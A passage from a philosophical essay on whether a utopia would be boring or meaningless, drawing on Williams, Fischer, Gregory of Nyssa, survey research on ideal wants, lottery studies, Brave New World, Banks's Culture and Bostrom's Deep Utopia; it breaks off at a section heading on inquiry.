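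The American philosopher John Martin Fischer rejects the first horn. He distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures, which a person has little reason to want again, from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that she can has no reason to climb it twice, but she can keep enjoying good food, sex, music and prayer if she spaces them out. Shelly Kagan suspects that even these would become boring. He thinks that after billions of great paintings, she could still find one she hadn't seen, but it wouldn't be new in any way that could engage her. Fischer replies that this treats art as a supply of information. He compares art to friendship, which nobody claims to have exhausted by having many friends.

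Fischer and a co-author add that Williams seems to picture a library with a fixed stock of books, which an immortal reader must eventually finish. But people keep writing novels, and an old novel can mean something different to a reader who has lived longer. The two also expect new diseases to keep medical researchers busy, but that is less reassuring to someone planning a utopia, because new diseases cause suffering.

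Defenders of Williams can reply that repeatable pleasures satisfy only conditional desires. A woman may want dinner as long as she is alive without thinking dinner a reason to stay alive. Some people are like this, but others seem to need only a steady supply of meals, music and company to be glad of another year. The philosopher Connie Rosati concludes that whether a very long life becomes tedious depends on the person, since some people find nearly everything interesting and others bore easily. Boredom is therefore not inevitable, but it remains a risk. A society of very long-lived people should expect some of them to become as bored as Elina, and would have to decide whether they may refuse the next dose, as she did.

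Other critics worry that immortals would still care about things but would keep putting off doing anything about them. Martha Nussbaum and Todd May both argue that people pursue love and work intensely partly because their time is short. An immortal who wanted to write a novel could always put it off. Fischer replies that the only immortality people could realistically hope for is freedom from ageing and disease, and that accidents would still kill them. The biologist Steven Austad estimated in 2010 that such people would live 5,775 years on average. Even someone who could not die would sometimes have to act promptly, for example to see a baby's first steps or to visit the pyramids before they crumble.

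The second horn of the dilemma is also weaker than it looks. People change a good deal within an ordinary life. A girl of eight may have no interest in anything she will care about at forty, yet she has good reason to want to grow up. How the change happens seems to be what matters. If her new interests grow out of her own experience, the later life is recognisably hers, whereas if her mind were suddenly rewritten, the resulting person might not be her. Over ten thousand years, even gradual changes could produce someone with whom she has nothing in common, and she may have no reason now to care about that person. But at each stage she could have a reason to want the next one, which is enough to avoid Elina's position.

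### Origen's souls and Gregory's answer

Christian theologians faced a similar problem much earlier. Origen of Alexandria taught in *On First Principles*, in the third century, that rational beings began in the contemplation of God and fell away from it. He blamed carelessness and the misuse of free will, and another cause attributed to him is *koros*, Greek for satiety. Scholars dispute how much weight he gave satiety, because most of the book survives only in a Latin translation and some of the plainest statements of the doctrine come from his opponents. If souls could tire of the best thing there is, they might tire of it again after returning to it, and no heaven would be secure.

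Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, answered that souls can never have enough of God because God has no limit. In *The Life of Moses* he argues that only evil could limit goodness, and that there is no evil in God. A soul that moves towards God therefore never arrives, and its desire grows with everything it receives. Scholars call this endless progress *epektasis*, from St Paul's word for straining forward. As in Hobbes's account of happiness, desire never stops in Gregory's heaven, but the insecurity is gone. Schopenhauer's pendulum does not apply either, because Gregory's souls enjoy wanting more.

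But an endless supply of good is not enough. Suppose each age of a soul's life adds half as much good as the age before. Something new always comes, but the total never exceeds twice what the first age gave, since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. After ten ages the soul has had more than 99.9 per cent of all it will ever get. This progress would be endless, but it might feel very like Kagan's billionth painting. Gregory partly avoids this difficulty in *On the Soul and the Resurrection*, where he compares the soul to a vessel that grows larger as God fills it. Later gains need not shrink if the soul's capacity to receive them keeps growing. A secular utopia can't offer an infinite God, but it might be able to increase people's capacity for good.

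### Curing boredom by changing the mind

A utopia might also simply remove boredom. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Peer, a man who lives as software, rewrites his own mind so that carving table legs enthrals him, and he makes more than 160,000 of them. A hedonist has no objection as long as Peer's pleasure is as great as any other he could have had.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, objects to Peer's way of life in *Complex Novelty* (2008). He founded fun theory, which LessWrong's *Fun Theory* describes as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. He thinks people want to encounter and learn from things that really are new, so the feeling of novelty is not enough. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) he argues that a mind incapable of boredom would search for the best available experience and then repeat it for ever. To most people, a future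 made of one perfect moment repeated endlessly would seem to have lost nearly everything of value.

The hedonist can object that we would find Peer's life boring but he does not. This is a fair reply if boredom is merely an unpleasant feeling, but boredom is often also a sign that there is nothing more to gain from an activity. If a pianist has played Bach so often that she can no longer hear what is good in it, a treatment that restored her interest would cure something, because she still has plenty to gain from the music. Peer presumably gains nothing from his ten-thousandth table leg that he did not gain from the first hundred, so in his case the treatment hides the problem.

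Yudkowsky would rather let minds grow. An adult exhausts noughts and crosses in an afternoon but can spend a lifetime on chess, which a small child can't play at all. A larger mind gets through simple pleasures faster but can also enjoy more complicated ones, so growth prevents boredom only if new interests open up faster than the mind uses them up. Yudkowsky is optimistic that they will, but this is a guess, because nobody has observed such minds.

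The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic still. He thinks the best possible future would differ from a repaired version of today's world more as being awake differs from being asleep than as a beach holiday differs from a dull job. He takes people's best moments of joy, love or beauty as proof that life can be at least that good, and argues that much better experiences must be possible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most, far below the physical limits, and small changes in its chemistry already make a great difference to how life feels.

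The first step shows only that a *moment* can be that good, and Orwell would say that such moments are good partly because they are rare. The second step infers that experience has room for improvement because brains do. Carlsmith admits that he could be wrong here, and his best guess at why is that human values may be too limited to benefit much from the extra room. He also borrows Bostrom's example of apes that try to list the advantages of becoming human and think only of bananas. If people are as bad at imagining a perfect society, that would help explain why Orwell found the imagined ones so dull.

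Carlsmith also expects that people who really understood such a future would recognise in it what they had loved all along. The second horn of Williams's dilemma requires this kind of recognition, but Carlsmith states it as a belief and gives little argument for it. A cautious person could test it by changing in small steps and deciding after each one whether to go on. Peer can't run that test, because he has removed the boredom that might have led him to stop.

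## What people say they want, and how they fare when need is lifted

Hobbes thought that people never stop desiring, and Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of reasons to go on living. Neither had survey data, but psychologists have since asked thousands of people how much of various good things they would choose if there were no limits.

### Ideals short of the maximum

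Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people to choose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. Their first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions. Their second had 5,650 in 27 countries, down from the 6,239 given in the abstract because the researchers removed people who failed an attention check. In both studies the average ideal was around 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum. In the first study, more than a third wanted complete health, but fewer than one in ten wanted complete happiness.

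In an essay for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Hornsey suggests that these people may have accurate intuitions about what makes a life fulfilling. If so, their answers support the premise that a good life needs some difficulty. But the top of the happiness scale, 100, was labelled "only happiness, no sadness ever", so someone who wanted as much joy as possible but would still want to grieve for a dead friend had to choose a lower number.

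The answers about health raise another doubt, because most people chose less than complete health and it is hard to see why they would want any illness. *Too healthy for your own good?*, a reply from a site that campaigns for longer lives, asks whether anyone has ever felt so healthy that it seemed time to get sick. Presumably many respondents used 80 to mean "very good", and they may have answered the happiness question in the same way. People are much more willing to give up all illness than all sadness, and this difference is therefore better evidence than the average answer to either question.

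The researchers also asked about nine features of an ideal society, including morality, equality of opportunity and crime. In the first study, the average answer was a little over 70 out of 100. Few of these people seem to have wanted the flawless society that critics of utopia attack, although some of the items, such as "absolute ambition in all things", were odd ones to maximise.

Two of the personal questions, on IQ and lifespan, had no upper limit. The average ideal IQ in the first study was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers at 228. The Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life* gives a median of about 130. Participants had seen a diagram that ended at 160, labelled "exceptionally gifted", which may have lowered their answers. Asked how long they would want to live if they aged normally,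 people gave a median of 90 years. With a pill for eternal youth, the median rose to only 120, though 29 per cent of the first sample wrote "forever".

Williams would have expected most people to set a limit, but the limits people give are not very firm. In China, the median answer with the pill fell from about 200 years in the first study to 120 in the second, while in Peru it rose from 150 to 500. The longevity campaigners suggest that respondents may have imagined being the only person to get the pill, and so outliving everyone they loved. That is plausible, since far more people accepted an experience machine when their families had already entered their own. A utopia would presumably offer the pill to everybody.

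Hornsey and colleagues had predicted lower ideals in what psychologists call holistic cultures, which are shaped by traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Taoism. People in these cultures tend to expect good and bad to occur together and to turn into each other. In the second study they averaged 72 on the five scales, against 78 elsewhere. When asked how long they would choose to live if they stayed young, they gave a median of 100 years, against 150. The researchers found no reliable difference in people's overall ideals for society. They considered whether Asian respondents avoid the ends of scales, but people in Indonesia and the Philippines, which the researchers did not class as holistic, had some of the highest personal ideals. The researchers did not measure holistic thinking itself, so something else about these countries could explain the gap.

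Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, reanalysed data on ideal life satisfaction from 61 countries. They conclude that wanting the greatest possible happiness is typical of "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic) societies. If so, a planner who made maximum happiness the goal for everyone would be imposing a local ideal. Still, the cultural gap in Hornsey's data is only about six points, and both groups' ideals are well below 100.

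### A limited want for money

Economics textbooks often state that people have unlimited wants. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this on 7,860 people in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. They asked participants to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose how much money they wanted in it. They presented the sums as lottery prizes so that nobody would be put off by the work or crime that a fortune might require (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). The prizes ran from US$10,000 to US$100 billion, each ten times the one before, and the odds of winning were the same for every prize.

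In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Between 8 and 39 per cent, depending on the country, chose $100 billion, enough to make them the richest person in the world at the time. Those who chose $100 billion tended to be younger and to live in cities. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that few people chose $1 billion, but more chose the top prize.

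Someone who chose the top prize of $100 billion did not necessarily have unlimited wants. She might have hoped to spend $50 billion on ending malaria and had no use for the rest. People who chose the top prize were more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, although most still said they would spend it on themselves.

The larger group, who chose a limited sum, were not necessarily close to satiation either, because most people want money only as a means to other things. Suppose a woman invests $10 million and earns 2 per cent a year above inflation. She can spend $200,000 every year without depleting the original sum, so she can keep forming new wants all her life without needing a larger fortune. She may also want things that money cannot buy, such as her son's forgiveness. We can infer from her choice of prize how much she expects her wants to cost, but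 not whether she will ever stop having them.

She may also be wrong about the cost, because once she has $10 million she might want $20 million. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people's wants do grow this way. He used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car and a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people wanted about two more than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as incomes rose.

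In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the same surveys using all 11,865 participants, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups, and got a very different result. Richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants, and Bain adds in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that a substantial proportion of people had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money.

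The list of ten goods is a serious weakness. A family that owns nine of them can want at most one more, so it will look nearly satisfied even if it now wants a yacht. Bain accepts that the list is too short but fairly points out that economists did not object when Easterlin used it. Since both analyses rely on the list, neither can show whether new wants replace old ones. The answers about wealth in general are more useful, because people can spend money on things that aren't on the list.

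The two money studies make it hard to believe that everyone wants endless riches, but they don't show that people with enough money run out of things to want. This helps the defender of utopia, because if people can have all the wealth they want and still form other desires, ending scarcity need not leave them without a reason to act.

### Whole utopias and their parts

Karnofsky's *Visualizing Utopia* reports a survey in which no complete utopia averaged as high as 4 out of 5. Single features did much better, with "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all scoring at least 4.5.

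Arithmetic may explain part of this gap. Suppose a utopia has ten features and 90 per cent of people like each one. If their dislikes are unrelated, only about 35 per cent will like all ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A description can therefore disappoint most readers even if each feature in it is popular.

The best-scoring description emphasised freedom. Its people could do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else's life, and technology and wealth had made everything affordable. This surprised Karnofsky, because most of his respondents were on the political left. A utopia built around government did very badly. In the winning description, everyone was also happy and fulfilled and had strong friendships, which gave it an obvious advantage. But a version without any mention of happiness, wealth or fulfilment still came third.

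Karnofsky thinks that utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because the writer has removed conflict, and homogeneous because it is hard to describe many different ways of life at once, so readers imagine everyone living the same way. They sound alien because readers notice the absence of things they value in their present lives but could not easily name. His example is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on art, sport and study. Karnofsky finds that nearly every sentence describes an improvement, yet he pictures fake smiles and people playing tennis while wondering what it is all for.

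Two of these reasons mainly concern how a utopia is described. A society could allow many ways of life even if no paragraph could convey them, and strangeness wears off. Karnofsky suspects that today's world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago, but someone who lived through the changes one at a time might have been content with them.

The complaint about dullness is different because it may identify a real fault. Karnofsky himself says that people get satisfaction and meaning from overcoming challenges, that friends often bond by facing trouble together, and that jokes are usually at someone's expense. If he is right, a society without any conflict would be worse to live in, not just worse to read about. His survey can't show whether he is right, because it recorded only first reactions to short texts, and people may dislike the sound of a place where they would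 come to be happy.

### After the prize

Because lotteries award money at random, researchers can use them to study how people fare when they get what they wanted. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They received 3,362 responses, and the prizes totaled $277 million. In one lottery, they compared each big winner with non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. In the others, they compared people who had won different amounts under the same rules.

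The winners were more satisfied with their lives. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the 0-to-10 scale. If the effect grows in proportion to the prize, someone who won $500,000 would gain a little over a third of a point. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero. Much of the gain in life satisfaction seems to have come from feeling financially secure, since the effect shrank by 73 per cent after the researchers accounted for satisfaction with finances.

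Many psychologists would have expected even this gain to fade. *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* gives several reasons. People may return to an inborn level of happiness, judge their lives against their neighbours' lives, or raise their aspirations as their circumstances improve. The last idea is called the hedonic treadmill because it likens people chasing happiness to runners who get nowhere. The most famous evidence for it is a 1978 study in which Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 Illinois lottery winners with 22 other people and found no significant difference in happiness.

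Brickman's sample of 22 winners is too small to show that money makes no difference. When Lindqvist and colleagues converted his result to their scale, the effect on happiness was almost identical to the one they had found, but its margin of error was nearly twice as wide. In their own data, the gain in life satisfaction showed no sign of fading, even among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. They could not randomise the year in which people won, so early and late winners may differ in other ways. Still, the results fit the treadmill theory poorly, because these winners adapted only partly, if at all, in how they judged their lives.

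The winners also reduced their work only modestly. This is weak evidence that people value work for its own sake, because most of the winners could not have afforded to stop. The average prize was about $106,000, a little over two years' disposable income for the typical household in the sample ($47,000 a year). Sweden had also met most of its people's basic needs before the draw.

Unlike a lottery, a utopia would enrich everyone. If lottery winners are satisfied partly because they are better off than their neighbours, that effect would shrink if the neighbours won too. On the other hand, leisure might be worth more to each person if everyone had it, since a winner whose friends all work has nobody to spend a free Tuesday with.

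### Losing work

Unemployment gives people more free time but less money. In the early 1930s the social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed fewer library books than before. Later surveys have generally found that unemployed people are less satisfied with life than people in work, even when researchers allow for the difference in income.

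Marienthal is a poor preview of utopia because its people lacked what they most wanted, including money and jobs. The later surveys are more troubling for the defender of utopia, because they suggest that a job gives people something besides pay, perhaps company, a routine or the respect of others. Some of this depends on other people still having jobs. A man who is out of work may feel ashamed in front of neighbours who leave for the office each morning, and he would have less reason to feel ashamed if none of them did. But he may also miss being useful, and that would not change just because his neighbours were no longer needed either.

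## Agency when human effort is not needed

A man who misses being useful has not lost his agency, since he can still choose ends and act on them. He only lacks anyone who depends on the result. Critics of utopia often use "loss of agency" for this and for several other misfortunes, and a society can inflict one of them without the rest. There are five worth separating:

- People lose *choice* when somebody else settles what they will want or do. A school that trains a boy from infancy to want nothing except to be a porter takes away his choice.
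- People lose *effectiveness* when they still choose but their actions no longer bring about what they intend, like a driver whose steering has failed.
- People stop *being needed* when the result would come about without them. A watchman may still catch burglars in a building with a perfect alarm, but the owner could send him home.
- People lose *achievement* when success no longer takes effort or skill, as it would if a pill made everyone fluent in Italian.
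- People lose *collective self-government* when they stop deciding together on the rules they live under.

Strictly speaking, people lose agency only if they lose choice. The other losses may still make a life worse. Two fictional societies, Huxley's World State and Iain M. Banks's Culture, impose very different combinations of them.

### The World State

Conditioning takes choice away from nearly everyone in *Brave New World*. In chapter 16, Mustapha Mond, the Controller of Western Europe, tells three dissidents that people "never want what they can't get". He compares conditioning to a bottle that each person stays inside for life. An Epsilon, a member of the lowest caste, has a bottle so narrow that he cannot help doing his job, while an Alpha, a member of the highest, has room for some free choice. Mond once chose between exile, where he could have continued his work in physics, and a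 place on the Controllers' Council.

Most citizens in Brave New World still manage to do what they set out to do, and they even seem to be needed. The lower castes work seven and a half hours a day, and a third of the population lives on the land. But Mond, one of the world's rulers, admits that the state could synthesise all its food and that the Inventions Office has thousands of plans for saving labour. He says he holds them back for the workers' own good. He claims that when the government put Ireland on a four-hour day, the Irish became restless and took more soma, the state's happiness drug. Even within the story this is poor evidence against leisure, because nobody had taught the Irish to do anything with it.

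The farm workers are useful only because Mond refuses to replace them. If they found out, many would probably feel less useful, even though their work would feed as many people as before. Perhaps people enjoy being needed only while they believe nobody created the need for their benefit.

The World State also removes achievement. In chapter 17 Mond boasts that soma makes people patient and forgiving, which used to take years of "hard moral training". Helmholtz Watson, one of the dissidents, writes slogans for the state with great skill but has nothing to write about. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, treats him as an epic writer without a heroic subject. Mond thinks stability requires this, since tragedies need an unstable society. But Helmholtz lacks subjects because the state has abolished parents, marriage and lasting love, and a society could be stable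 without abolishing them.

Mond's case against self-government rests on an experiment in Cyprus. The Controllers settled 22,000 Alphas on the island, gave them farms and factories, and let them manage their own affairs. Those with low-grade jobs schemed to get better ones, and those with good jobs schemed to keep them. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again. Mond concludes that a society of Alphas is bound to fail. But the Alphas quarrelled over low-grade work, and the Inventions Office could presumably have automated much of it.

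Huxley sided only partly with the dissidents. Farrell quotes essays from the same period in which Huxley calls human equality "manifestly untrue" and suggests that only a dictatorship might save a collapsing civilisation from anarchy. He seems to have minded the World State's stupid entertainments more than its citizens' lack of a vote.

### The Culture and its Minds

The Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Banks, is a galactic civilisation of thirty trillion people who have an enormous range of choice but almost nothing to contribute. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) writes that nothing there is compulsory. People can change sex, become biologically immortal, go into storage for a century or leave altogether. A murderer has less freedom, because a drone follows him for life to stop him killing again. Machines do the manufacturing, and human labour is indistinguishable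 from play. Minds, artificial intelligences far cleverer than any human, run the starships. The humans on board are unnecessary, and Banks puts their status somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites".

This much choice answers a well-known complaint in *Brave New World*. John, an outsider known as the Savage, claims "the right to be unhappy", and Mond replies that he is also claiming the right to have cancer and too little to eat. John needs the power to refuse comfort, which requires that comfort be available. In the Culture he could refuse the drugs and the medicine or move to a harsher civilisation, and so have what he wants without anyone else getting cancer.

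It is harder to say whether the Culture governs itself. Anyone may propose a vote on any issue, and each citizen has one vote. Before the great war against the Idirans, a religious empire, the ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority opposed to it declared themselves neutral, which few real states would allow. But machines vote too, and they usually carry out the decisions, while the humans are mostly liaison officers. In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath (2017) says that the Minds make all the important decisions, and The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* also describes them as governing. The citizens can make a collective decision but probably could not enforce it against the Minds, so they govern themselves only as long as the Minds cooperate.

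Heath, a philosopher, also doubts that the citizens' hobbies could give their lives meaning. He argues that hobbies are optional, so nothing would change if people gave them up. But some optional activities change a great deal, such as having a child or coaching a children's football team that would otherwise have no coach. Giving up a hobby makes no difference only if the hobby affects nobody else or someone else would take over at once. In the Culture a machine could nearly always take over, so Heath's real complaint is that nobody needs the citizens' efforts.

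Banks agrees that people "hate to feel useless". The Culture's remedy is Contact, an organisation that finds less advanced civilisations and interferes in their history, openly or secretly, for what it considers their own good. But Contact is a small part of the Culture, so most citizens feel useful only vicariously, as Banks himself says. Heath warns that people who get their sense of purpose from converting others have a strong motive to go on converting them. He thinks the Idiran war was so destructive, with 851.4 billion casualties, partly because defeat would have deprived either side of its purpose.

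In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky also objects that Contact's rescue work cannot give life a lasting meaning, because people should complete a rescue as fast as they can. "What happens when you run out of victims?" he asks. He adds that the Minds could do the work better and faster. He compares the Culture's humans to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who join the fight against the White Witch even though the lion Aslan defeats her. The humans need to be needed, he argues, but the Minds "usurp the role of main character" and do not need them.

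Yudkowsky asks whether readers would prefer the same wealth, health and technology without any Minds above them. Many probably would, but they would lose none of these things by choosing it. Their preference would therefore show only that they value the leading role somewhat, not that they would accept a poorer or more dangerous life to keep it. Few people have such a role now, and a bus driver in Leeds who decides nothing about the future of the species can still have a good life.

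His own proposal is either to keep superintelligences out of people's way or to design human-level minds with different emotions. He would also like existing people to grow into Minds gradually. A commenter on the essay objected that, among billions of people, someone will want to grow very fast, and once she becomes a Mind she can make everyone else's efforts unnecessary again. A society could prevent that only by limiting how fast people may improve themselves, which would restrict her choice in order to keep the others needed.

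### Bostrom's solved world

The Culture at least has other civilisations to reform. Bostrom imagines a future without even that outlet. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what would be left for people to do if superintelligent AI arrived and everything went well. His solved world goes beyond the present one in four steps:

1. It is *post-scarcity*, so everyone has plenty of material goods.
2. It is *post-work*, so machines do the jobs and nobody has to earn a living.
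3. It is *post-instrumental*, so no practical purpose requires human effort, even in private life.
4. Human nature is open to redesign, so people can change their bodies, abilities and feelings at will.

Some jobs might survive the second step. The writer Calum Chace reports Bostrom's suggestion that customers may want a conscious being, or one with moral status, to provide certain services. Someone confessing a sin, for example, may want a priest who can understand guilt. But conscious machines could eventually take over those jobs too.

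Bostrom calls redundancy "shallow" if it affects only jobs and "deep" if it affects nearly everything else people do for a purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also called *Deep Utopia*, gives exercise and learning as examples. Suppose a company replaces an accountant with software. Her redundancy is shallow because she still has to exercise to be fit and study to speak Italian. It becomes deep when tiny robots can condition her body while she sleeps and an AI can edit Italian into her brain. She can still exercise and study if she enjoys them, but she no longer needs to.

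Parenting is a harder case. Chace says even parenting could become deeply redundant, because robots could be better parents. A robot might teach a girl better than her father and never lose its temper. But a girl who already loves her father wants him, not the best carer available, so a robot could not simply take his place. This reply is less convincing for a newborn, who has no such relationship yet and might become just as attached to a robot.

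Chace adds that raising children would take up too little of a very long life to give it purpose. Raising a child for twenty years takes a quarter of an 80-year life but only 5 per cent of the 400 years that people in the Culture may live, and by convention they each give birth to just one child. But a father still matters to his daughter after she turns twenty, and they might be close for centuries.

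### Five defences against futility

The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against a life without purpose. Two of them concern how life feels. Hedonic valence is how pleasant an experience is, and experience texture is how rich and interesting it is. People with enhanced minds could take intense pleasure in natural beauty or quantum physics. This might widen their choices, since only someone who can follow quantum physics can choose to spend a year on it. Otherwise it restores none of the five things lost, because people could enjoy these experiences without doing anything else.

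Another defence is autotelic activity, or doing something for its own sake. It lets people use their ability to choose and makes their actions effective again. A machine can make a woman fit, but if she wants to take a walk, it cannot take the walk for her. Her walk may achieve nothing else, and nobody needs her to take it, but it brings about exactly what she intended.

People can add achievement to their lives through artificial purpose, which means pursuing a goal they don't have to pursue, under conditions that make it difficult. Climbers on Everest already do this. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that they could hire a helicopter but would think it cheating. The philosopher Bernard Suits likewise expected games to be central to life in utopia.

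Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists understood genes and training completely, a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter could lift after two years of the perfect programme. This would spoil the suspense, but she would still have to train for two years, and the lift would be just as heavy. Alexander's worry is stronger when people can buy new bodies, because success may then depend on the body and not on anything the athlete does. Competitors would need to agree on limits and a way to enforce them.

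Only the last defence, sociocultural entanglement, can make people needed. It covers activities whose value depends on who does them, such as caring for someone you love or making a present by hand. A machine could knit a boy a better scarf than his grandmother did, but it wouldn't be the one she made for him. Alexander also mentions religious rituals and honouring ancestors. If a woman wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can fulfil that wish.

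People could also create a need on purpose. In one scheme that Alexander describes, Ann promises to be sad unless Ben climbs Everest, and alters her brain if necessary to make sure of it. Ben then has to climb to make her happy, and Ann helps him by giving him a purpose. Alexander finds this gimmicky. The scheme does make Ben needed, so his objection suggests that being needed isn't all that matters. The scheme seems silly because Ann has created the problem just so that Ben can solve it, much as Mond does for his farm workers.

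None of the five defences restores self-government. Alexander thinks politics, which Bostrom barely touches on, might be another source of meaning. His example starts from Bostrom's brief mention of zones where utopia is suspended, so that a climber who falls can die. People would have to decide whether such zones should be legal, and whether a dying climber may call for help after promising not to. An AI could predict the results of each rule, but people would still have to decide how much danger to let one another choose. They could hand that decision over as well, but they would then be giving up self-government they could still exercise.

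### Does meaning require producing value?

People can enjoy their lives and still wonder what the point is. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Hammerton reports that Bostrom concedes life in deep utopia would not meet this requirement, because human effort would be redundant.

Bostrom may be conceding too much, because redundant effort can still produce something. If two surgeons are free and one operates, she has saved the patient's life, even though the other would have saved it just as well. Likewise, a man who cooks dinner for his friends has produced a dinner, even if a machine could have cooked it. Metz's requirement rules out redundant people only if producing value means making the world better than it would have been without them.

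The problem is stronger when machines are better than people as well as available. If a robot surgeon kills fewer patients, a human who insists on operating puts the patient at risk to give her own life meaning, and she should stop. Deep redundancy would therefore rule out much of the work that other people most depend on. It would leave plenty of activities in which being worse than a machine does little harm, such as cooking for friends.

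Bostrom himself replies that producing value may not be necessary. According to Hammerton, he argues that people could orient themselves towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good things around them, and that deep utopia would give them more opportunities for this than the present world does. The idea has some merit. A bedridden old man who delights in his grandchildren and in Schubert does not seem to lead a meaningless life, although he can do very little. But his life may seem meaningful partly because of what he did before he fell ill. A clearer test would be someone who had loved good things all her life and never contributed to any of them, and people will disagree about whether her life was meaningful.

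Bostrom also develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", under which people can live meaningfully without actively producing good. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals.

Hammerton's more damaging criticism applies if meaning really would decline. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for this, but he does not say how to weigh one against the other. Suppose a woman's life today scores 6 for meaning and 5 for experience, and would score 2 and 10 in deep utopia. If both count equally, her total rises from 11 to 12. If meaning counts double, her total falls from 17 to 14. A hedonist would give meaning no weight except as a source of pleasure, while someone else might say that no amount of pleasure can replace it. Without a view about the weights, we cannot tell whether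 she should want to live there. A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* similarly complains that Bostrom runs out of time on page 427 with his question unanswered.

The weight people give to purpose might also change. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) objects that Bostrom caters to people much like himself, left-leaning academics in rich Western countries, and mentions only briefly that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. Someone who lived for millions of years might feel very differently about needing one. This is a reasonable warning against treating a local attitude as part of human nature. But people who can redesign their minds could also remove the wish to be useful just because it was inconvenient. An adult who did so after careful thought would be exercising her own choice, while a government that did it to every child would be making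 the choice for them, as Mond's government does in *Brave New World*.

### Should a doctor regret the end of disease?

Suppose medicine ends all disease, and a doctor who has treated patients for thirty years has nothing left to treat. If being needed is good in itself, she has lost something good and has at least some reason to regret that disease has ended.

A doctor who is no longer needed may well be sad, but she has also lost her colleagues, a use for her skill and her patients' gratitude. To find out whether being needed matters in itself, we have to keep those other things fixed. Suppose two doctors in neighbouring towns treat equally many patients equally well. One has an idle colleague who could have treated them all, and the other works alone. Only the doctor who works alone is needed, but it is hard to see how this makes her life better. She can't take a holiday or fall ill without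 worrying. Both doctors cure people, and this seems to be what they have reason to value.

If disease ended, doctors could no longer cure anyone. But a doctor cures people so that they will be well, and they would be. If she wanted disease back so that she could treat it, we would doubt that she had ever cared much about her patients. She can still miss her work without wanting disease to return. In the same way, a father may miss carrying his small daughter upstairs, but he would be a bad father if he wished that she had never learned to walk.

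Someone who believes that being needed is good in itself could say that the harm of disease outweighs this good. But this implies that a mild enough illness would be worth keeping for the doctors' sake. If a thousand doctors could be useful by treating one man's weekly headache, their combined benefit might exceed his pain, but he could still fairly object to their keeping him ill.

The belief is more plausible about needs that harm nobody. A pianist who wants to play duets needs a partner, and her need isn't something a good society ought to cure. A machine could play the other part flawlessly, but she may want to play with her friend, even if the friend makes mistakes. If the friend is the retired doctor, the doctor is needed again without anyone having to fall ill.

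## Whether problems can run out, and whether chosen obstacles can replace them

Critics who conclude, in (3), that no problem would remain in a utopia usually consider only problems of *need*, which arise because people lack something they must have, such as food or a cure. People also have problems of *inquiry*, which arise because they don't know or understand something, and problems of *living together*, which arise because they want incompatible things. Finally, people have *self-set* problems, which they take on although they could have avoided them. A difficult duet, for example, gives the pianist and the retired doctor something to work at without anyone having to fall ill.

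In *The Grasshopper*, a dialogue first published in 1978, Suits (2014) imagines a society where the only problems left are ones people set themselves. Machines that obey telepathic orders do all the work, people have solved every interpersonal problem "by appropriate methods", and they have acquired all the knowledge there is (quoted in Yorke, 2019, *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay*).

Problems of living together are harder to get rid of than the problems machines could solve. A perfect psychology might cure quarrels that come from fear or jealousy, but a perfectly sane couple may still disagree about whether to have a child. To solve that problem by treatment, somebody would have to change what one of them wants. A society can therefore get rid of all such problems only by taking away some of people's choice about what to want.

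### Can inquiry come to an end?

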